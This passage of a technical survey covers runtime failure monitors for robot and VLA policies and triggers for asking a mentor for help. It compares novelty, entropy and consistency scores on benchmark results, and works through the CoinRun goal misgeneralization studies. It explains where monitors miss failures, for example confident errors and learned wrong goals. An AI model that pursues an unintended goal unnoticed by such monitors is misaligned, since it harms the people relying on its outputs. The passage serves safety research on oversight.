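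The monitor did worse when the setting changed. In some altered settings, such as a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula, most scores with thresholds from ordinary runs flagged most rollouts, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that the successful runs were often slow and jerky, so some of these alarms may have been reasonable. Calibrating on successes from the new setting helped, but a team that can collect those successes already knows much of what it wanted to learn from the monitor.

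Differences in run length can also make a monitor look better than it is. Failed rollouts usually run longer than successful ones, because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. One rival method, STAC, samples 256 possible plans at every step, compares them with the previous step's plans and adds up the differences. In the simulated tests, its alarms usually came after the average successful run had finished. Römer and colleagues found that scores added up over the whole run separate failures from successes mainly because failures last longer. A timer set to the longest successful run would catch many of the same failures, so it belongs in any comparison.

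### Requiring novelty and uncertain actions

Römer and colleagues built FIPER to avoid alarms on novel inputs that the policy can handle. It raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

The observation score applies random network distillation to the policy's own features. These policies output a chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and generate it partly at random, so the same observation can produce different chunks. For the action score, FIPER samples many chunks, sorts the proposed actions for each future step into bins, computes the entropy of the bins, and adds up the results over the chunk. It sums each score over a sliding window so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

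Entropy measures a policy's uncertainty better than variance does when several actions are good. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle at −1 metre on the left or +1 metre on the right, and half of the sampled plans choose each side. The variance is 1 and the entropy is log 2, or about 0.7. An incompetent policy whose plans spread evenly over ten bins between −1 and +1 has a variance of about 0.33 and an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3. Entropy correctly ranks the competent policy as more certain, but variance does the opposite.

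The five test tasks were sorting blocks into boxes, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object into place, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair to a target. The first three ran in simulation. Römer and colleagues varied the size, shape or starting position of the objects to create OOD conditions. The table shows averages over the five tasks. Detection time is when the monitor first raised an alarm in the failed rollouts it caught, as a share of the maximum rollout length.

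| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Observation novelty alone | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Action entropy alone | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Both (FIPER) | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.42 |

Requiring both novelty and the action score raised FIPER's accuracy by 0.11 over novelty alone and delayed the alarm by 12% of the maximum rollout length. Novelty alone was faster partly because it flagged nearly everything at the start on the T-shaped object, where its alarms came after 2% of the rollout on average and its accuracy was 0.55. Most of FIPER's advantage came from the action score, which reached an accuracy of 0.74 by itself. On stacking, a simple clustering of the policy's features was more accurate than FIPER, with 0.75 against 0.73.

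These figures depend on the threshold. With a separate limit for each time step, FIPER reached an accuracy of 0.78 and its average alarm came at 0.30. With a conformal band, the accuracy was the same but the average alarm came later, at 0.47. Replacing "and" with "or" in the alarm rule made the monitor nearly useless with the per-time-step limits, because it flagged every failure but also 95% of the successes.

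FIPER's rule can reduce the 90 needless alarms in the novelty–error table. Suppose the policy is uncertain on 9 of the 10 novel inputs it gets wrong and on 9 of the 90 it gets right. The monitor then raises 18 alarms, half of them for actual errors. It still misses all 20 errors on familiar inputs, and it now also misses one on a novel input.

The combined monitor would also miss the delivery robot's snowy courtyard. The image is novel, but the policy gives "forward" a probability of 0.97, so the action score stays low and the monitor raises no alarm. Catching confident errors on unfamiliar inputs is the classic reason for building a novelty detector, and a monitor that also requires uncertainty misses those errors. For a hazard like this, the engineers should let the novelty score raise an alarm by itself, with a stricter threshold.

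### Monitors of consistency and motion in 2026

A policy that plans in chunks makes overlapping predictions, and *Rewind-IL* computes the average squared difference between the newest plan and the previous one over the steps both cover. Suppose the previous plan put a gripper at heights of 1, 2 and 3 centimetres over the next three steps. A new plan of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9 gives a score of about 0.007. If the gripper drops its load and the policy now plans 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the score is 4.2.

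Zheng and colleagues compared this consistency score with novelty monitors on six real two-armed tasks. For their main policy type, it caught 92% of failures, while random network distillation and a version of FAIL-Detect each caught 91%. However, it falsely flagged only 2% of successful rollouts, compared with 34% for FAIL-Detect and 41% for random network distillation. Harmless changes in the policy's features were enough to trigger the novelty scores.

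Two choices favoured the consistency score. The researchers used the same very low false-alarm setting for every monitor and justified it by how well it suited their own monitor. They also ran FAIL-Detect with random network distillation instead of logpZO, the score that FAIL-Detect's designers found most consistent. Even so, tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points in false alarms.

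The score was weakest on folding a towel, where it caught only half of the failures. Cloth moves unpredictably, so successive plans disagree even when the policy is succeeding, and the threshold has to allow for that. The score can also miss failures in which the plans are consistent but wrong. Agia separates erratic failures, in which the plans keep changing, from failures of progress, in which the robot stalls or drifts while its plans agree. His monitor, Sentinel, uses STAC to detect erratic failures. To detect failures of progress, it sends video of the run to a vision-language model with questions about whether the robot is making progress on the task. The two methods together detected over 97% of failures in his tests of diffusion policies.

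Huang and colleagues' monitor for surgical robots learns how the camera's image features should change over a short window, given the robot's commands, and raises an alarm when the observed change doesn't fit. The table shows how many of 20 failed rollouts each monitor caught in a simulated needle-pickup task. The image-based monitors used the wrist camera.

| Failure | Motion model | logpZO | Random network distillation | Action entropy |
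|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blood on the lens | 20 | 20 | 14 | 3 |
| Insecure grasp | 18 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Robot moves differently than commanded | 20 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Needle slips | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The novelty scores for single frames detect blood on the lens well, because it makes every frame look strange. They mostly miss a slipping needle, because each frame still shows a needle and a gripper. Action entropy caught every insecure grasp but few of the other failures in the table. Over all four tasks, the motion model caught 95.6% of failures, logpZO 61.9% and random network distillation 42.2%, each with false alarms on 2.5% of successful rollouts. Action entropy caught 29.4% with no false alarms. Huang and colleagues deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, so the motion model's 87.8% on the 90 natural failures is a better guide to deployment than its 98.7% on the induced ones.

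All of these monitors watched policies trained for a single task. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy adapts a large pre-trained model to follow written instructions across many tasks, and there is much less evidence about whether novelty predicts its errors. According to Agia, VLA policies remain sensitive to lighting, object positions and the wording of instructions, and shifts too small to notice may make them unreliable. The SAFE monitor uses a VLA policy's internal features, but Huang and colleagues note that it needs recorded failures for training. Römer and colleagues left VLA policies to future work, though they expect their method to transfer because it doesn't need the policy's original training data.

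The instruction is part of a VLA policy's input, and the same kitchen scene calls for different actions under "put the cup away" and "fill the cup". A score calibrated on successful runs of one instruction therefore can't show whether the policy interprets another correctly.

### When to expect novelty to predict error

Novelty predicts errors best when the policy can't generalise beyond its training data. A network with no label for dogs gets every dog wrong, and a policy that learned to brake only on dry roads will brake too late on ice. In such cases the policy errs on nearly every novel input the detector finds, so nearly all the counts in the table's top row fall in the left cell.

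Novelty is more strongly linked to task failure when the policy can't undo its mistakes. Suppose a policy takes a bad action on 10% of novel steps, independently, and meets ten of them in a rollout. If any bad action ruins the task, as when a surgical robot cuts in the wrong place, the rollout fails 65% of the time. If the policy can usually correct itself on the next step, most of these rollouts succeed. In one test by Xu and colleagues, a person tugged at a towel while the robot folded it. The robot could still finish because its training data included some recoveries from similar disturbances.

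Novelty doesn't predict a policy's errors when the visual change is harmless, but people are poor judges of which changes are harmless. In Xu and colleagues' spill task, the robot had trained only on white and grey towels and usually failed with a green one, though a new towel colour sounds trivial. Raising a simulated camera by ten centimetres mid-rollout disturbed the policies less.

Novelty does not predict error when the input is familiar but the policy has learned the wrong goal. Suppose every parcel in the delivery robot's training went to the reception desk, and the policy learned to drive there whatever the address. Given a parcel for the laboratory, the robot takes the familiar corridor to reception. The images are ordinary, the policy's uncertainty is low, successive plans agree and the wheels respond as usual, so every score in this section stays low. Only a check on the outcome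 would catch the error, such as comparing the address with the robot's location before it hands over the parcel.

Engineers can settle much of this before deployment by filling in a separate table for each shift they expect, such as new posters, night lighting or wet floors. They would run the robot under supervision in each condition and record whether each rollout raised an alarm and whether the delivery succeeded. Small samples limit what they can conclude. If 30 rollouts past new posters all succeed, the failure rate under that shift could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. A handful of rollouts on wet floors is enough to justify keeping the alarm if most of them fail.

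## Using novelty alarms to ask for help

An alarm can trigger a request to a mentor, a person or stronger policy that chooses the action instead. The request takes the mentor's time whether or not the policy was about to make a mistake.

### When a request is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the policy errs given the alarm, C the cost of an error and c the cost of a request. If the mentor always prevents the error, asking is worthwhile when

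p · C > c.

If one alarm in ten precedes an error, as in the earlier novelty–error table, asking for help at every alarm is worthwhile only if an error is more than ten times as bad as a request. If the mentor prevents only 80% of errors, that threshold rises to 12.5 times.

The same rule applies to inputs that raise no alarm. In that table, the policy was also wrong on 2.2% of familiar inputs. If an error is five times as bad as a request, the delivery robot should never ask. At 20 times, it should ask on novel inputs only. Above 45 times, it should ask on every input. Even a perfect novelty detector therefore helps only when an error is between 10 and 45 times as bad as a request.

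Engineers should apply the rule separately to the alarms that a lower threshold adds, because the average over all alarms can hide their poor quality. Suppose a detector raises 100 alarms, 30 of them before errors, and a lower threshold adds 50 alarms, one of them before an error. At a cost ratio of 10, the added alarms are not worthwhile because only 2% of them precede errors, even though the overall rate of 21% looks acceptable.

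### A policy that ignores the coin

The rule assumes that the alarm comes before the error, which may not be true in goal misgeneralization. In this failure, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The delivery robot that takes every parcel to reception is an example.

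"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses CoinRun as its main example, a video game in which a character has to pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing had taught the agent to prefer the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but engineers can only do this if they know in advance what will vary.

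In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help could correct the failure. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that one step. They ran each method on 1,000 test levels with randomly placed coins, scoring 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise.

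Five of the triggers measured uncertainty about the action. The agent asked for help if

- its highest action probability was below a threshold,
- its highest logit was below a threshold,
- the probability of the action it had sampled was below a threshold,
- the logit of that sampled action was below a threshold, or
- the entropy of its action probabilities was above a threshold.

The thresholds were percentiles of the values recorded in training levels. Because the burden of asking for help varies so much between applications, Trinh and colleagues left it out of the reward and compared methods when they asked on the same share of steps.

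All five triggers did better than no help, even with few requests, and did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it encountered the coin. It may have become uncertain only when the level did not end as usual.

The request rates support this, because each threshold flagged almost exactly the same percentage of steps in test levels as in training levels. Over all steps, the uncertainty scores therefore distinguished the two kinds of level only about as well as chance (AUROC of about 0.5).

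### Novelty triggers and random requests

Trinh and colleagues then tried a novelty detector, Deep SVDD (support vector data description). It trains a network φ to map familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere around a centre c. The novelty score is the distance from that centre,

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖.

One version took the game image as input, and another took the agent's own features. The image version barely beat the uncertainty triggers, possibly because the coin covers so few pixels. The feature version did clearly better.

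Trinh and colleagues also tested a trigger that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, whatever was on the screen. It significantly outperformed the uncertainty triggers and roughly matched Deep SVDD. They suspect that random requests helped because many came early, before the agent had passed the coin. The feature version of Deep SVDD also asked throughout the level, and they found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin. Its advantage may have come from asking early rather than from recognising anything unusual.

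Two comparison policies were trained on the test levels to measure how much better a trigger could be. Each decided at every step whether the agent or the mentor should act. No real trigger could learn this way, because the conditions it must handle are unknown in advance. Both comparison policies did far better than every other trigger, and even better than the mentor acting alone. The table shows how often each asked for help.

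| Input to the comparison policy | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that received the image consistently handed control to the mentor when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy that received the features did so near ledges instead. Many coins lay on ledges, so this was a good strategy even without information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. If so, no formula applied to those features can detect that the coin has moved.

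This evidence is indirect. Once the comparison policy had learned a successful strategy of asking for help near ledges, training gave it little incentive to use a faint signal about the coin, so its behaviour doesn't prove that the signal was absent. Training a linear classifier to find the coin in the features would be a more direct test. The study also covers only one game and one training algorithm.

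### Nineteen environments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 23 methods and 19 environments. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), includes three grid mazes, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. Unlike the CoinRun study, it charges for requests. Each step on which the expert acts earns

r = R − α · R̄,

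where R is the ordinary reward, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is a price between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2. With α = 0.5, each request costs 0.1, so an agent that completes the task with 20 requests keeps 8 points. With α = 1, leaving the whole task to the expert earns about nothing. Danesh and colleagues tested several prices and scored each method by the area under the curve of average return against price.

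No method came first in more than three environments. Triggers based on logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, the reverse of their order in CoinRun. Asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Deep SVDD was the only novelty detector in the benchmark, so the results are weak evidence about Mahalanobis distances or dynamics scores.

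Choosing a threshold was difficult because the expert and the test tasks weren't available during training. Danesh and colleagues simulated both by training a weakened agent on fewer tasks and letting the fully trained agent play the expert. They then picked the threshold that worked best for this pair. Methods tuned this way led in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the procedure requires knowing how well the agent performs on the test tasks, and the researchers excluded environments where they couldn't train a suitable weakened agent, so the benchmark somewhat favours the procedure.

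Tuning under the real test conditions helped little except in two games, one of them CoinRun. Replacing the triggers with policies trained on the test tasks helped substantially in 10 environments. The main weakness was therefore the triggers, most of which compare one score with one threshold. In 15 environments, the trained policies did better when their input included the raw observation than when they had only the agent's features or action probabilities, which fits the CoinRun diagnosis.

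The experts in YRC-Bench are trained policies or hand-written programs, which don't tire, get distracted or misread a scene. The penalty for a request is also constant within each test, whereas for a human operator, a request that interrupts an hour of other work may be far more disruptive than a second one a minute later. All the tasks are short episodes, so the benchmark doesn't test how a mentor and a robot work together over months.

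### Guarantees for asking in unfamiliar states

In theory, an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking for help in unfamiliar states. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that must avoid irreparable errors while it learns. Let μ(x, y) be the chance that action y avoids a catastrophe on input x. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these values over all steps. At 0.999 per step, that chance falls to 0.37 after 1,000 steps, so a low average risk per step is not enough.

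Their central assumption is local generalisation. If the mentor's action for input x′ is used for another input x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by a limited amount:

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where π is the mentor's policy and L is a constant. Advice about one situation thus remains nearly as good in similar ones.

This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of requests falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and makes the safe action in each independent of the others, so an agent that makes few requests has to guess in most sections.

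A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. Apart from occasional random requests that keep the learner up to date, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Propose an action, using a learner that favours policies that have agreed with the mentor so far.
2. Among the inputs where the agent asked because of unfamiliarity, find the nearest one for which the mentor chose that same action.
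3. Ask the mentor if the distance exceeds a limit, and otherwise take the proposed action.

The second step is a nearest-neighbour novelty score with k = 1, but it compares the input only with cases that support the proposed action. It can raise an alarm in a familiar place if the action is new there, such as driving forward at the glass door. The learner keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance limit keeps the risk added by each mistake small. As the number of steps grows, both the total added risk and the rate of requests approach zero.

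*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions can permanently change their situation. The bound on requests for help grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of state dimensions. The table applies this formula to a million steps, ignoring constant factors.

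| Dimensions | Share of steps with a request |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the share would fall to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from logged data could reduce the requests.

They also acknowledge that the agent must compute distances between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect OOD detector. The theory therefore assumes a solution to the problem that made the CoinRun triggers fail. If the CoinRun agent's features do omit the coin, a scene with a coin and the same scene without one are close together in those features, although the right actions differ. Local generalisation then fails for distances between features, so the guarantee no longer holds.

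The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) does not use distances. It keeps a large set of possible world-models, each weighted by how well it explains past observations. It selects the most probable models until their combined weight reaches β, then picks the plan with the best worst-case reward among them. If every plan has a worst-case reward of zero, the agent asks the mentor. It may also ask when a model sampled according to these weights predicts that the mentor would do much better.

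Suppose E is an event that has never happened, such as a robot driving through a glass door. The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time without the mentor is at most

(1 − β) / w_E,

where w_E is the initial weight of a world-model that is correct until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If w_E is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires β = 0.99999. Designers don't need to describe E, or even to have thought of it, as long as computing whether it has happened is not too complex for the agent's models. The agent also eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of asking goes to zero.

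These results require the true world and the mentor's policy to be among the models the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models. The results on performance and requests hold only in the limit, so they don't bound how often the agent asks in its first year. Like the other guarantees, these depend on the mentor, because an agent that matches a careless mentor is not safe.

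### When to hand over control

Requests for help also produce training data, and their timing affects how useful the data is. In the DAgger method, an expert shows the right actions in states that the policy has reached, and the policy then trains on them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TimelyDAgger* that an early takeover records much that the robot can already do, while a late one misses part of what it needs to learn. In a simulated drawer task with an unfamiliar object position, they trained the policy on the same number of expert actions for each takeover time. It then succeeded 42% of the time if the expert had taken over immediately and 78% if the expert had taken over at step 80.

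Their trigger monitors a vision-language-action policy at the point where the vision-language part passes its features z to the part that generates actions. The novelty score measures how far z lies from the main principal components of ordinary features:

s = ‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖,

where μ is the average feature vector and P projects onto those components. The first threshold comes from the highest scores in successful rollouts. After each takeover, the method adjusts it. If the expert began by reversing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, and the threshold falls. If the expert did what the policy would have done anyway, the request came too early, and the threshold rises.

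After retraining, policies that used this method had the highest success rate in 13 of 15 task-policy combinations. Unlike in CoinRun, the policies' own features reflected shifts that mattered. Their pretraining on far broader data may explain the difference. In the simulations, the expert was a program that could finish the task from any takeover state. The test on a physical robot covered one cable-insertion task, with 30 trials per method in each of two conditions.

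The best time to ask for help, from the standpoint of learning, may be too late for safety. The operator of a surgical robot would probably accept some redundant training data in return for an earlier takeover.

Some methods decide when to ask for help without using novelty. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) trains language-model agents to decide when to consult a stronger model, with three training runs on each of three benchmarks. The nine resulting policies mostly differed in when they asked. However, when they had asked before and the evidence so far was clean, eight of them consulted again just before delivering a result, which was the last chance to catch a mistake.

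*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines when the predicted value of advice justifies its cost. In a small pilot, the agents had used most of their budget before the environment changed, and they made only one or two requests afterwards. Agents that stored advice and discarded it when it seemed out of date took 150 episodes to recover, compared with 92 for agents that stored none. The paper describes this comparison as inconclusive because so little of the budget remained, and outlines a plan to repeat it with part of the budget in reserve. The delivery robot would need a similar reserve, because with 20 requests a day it could use them all on new posters in the morning and have none left when it reached the snow.
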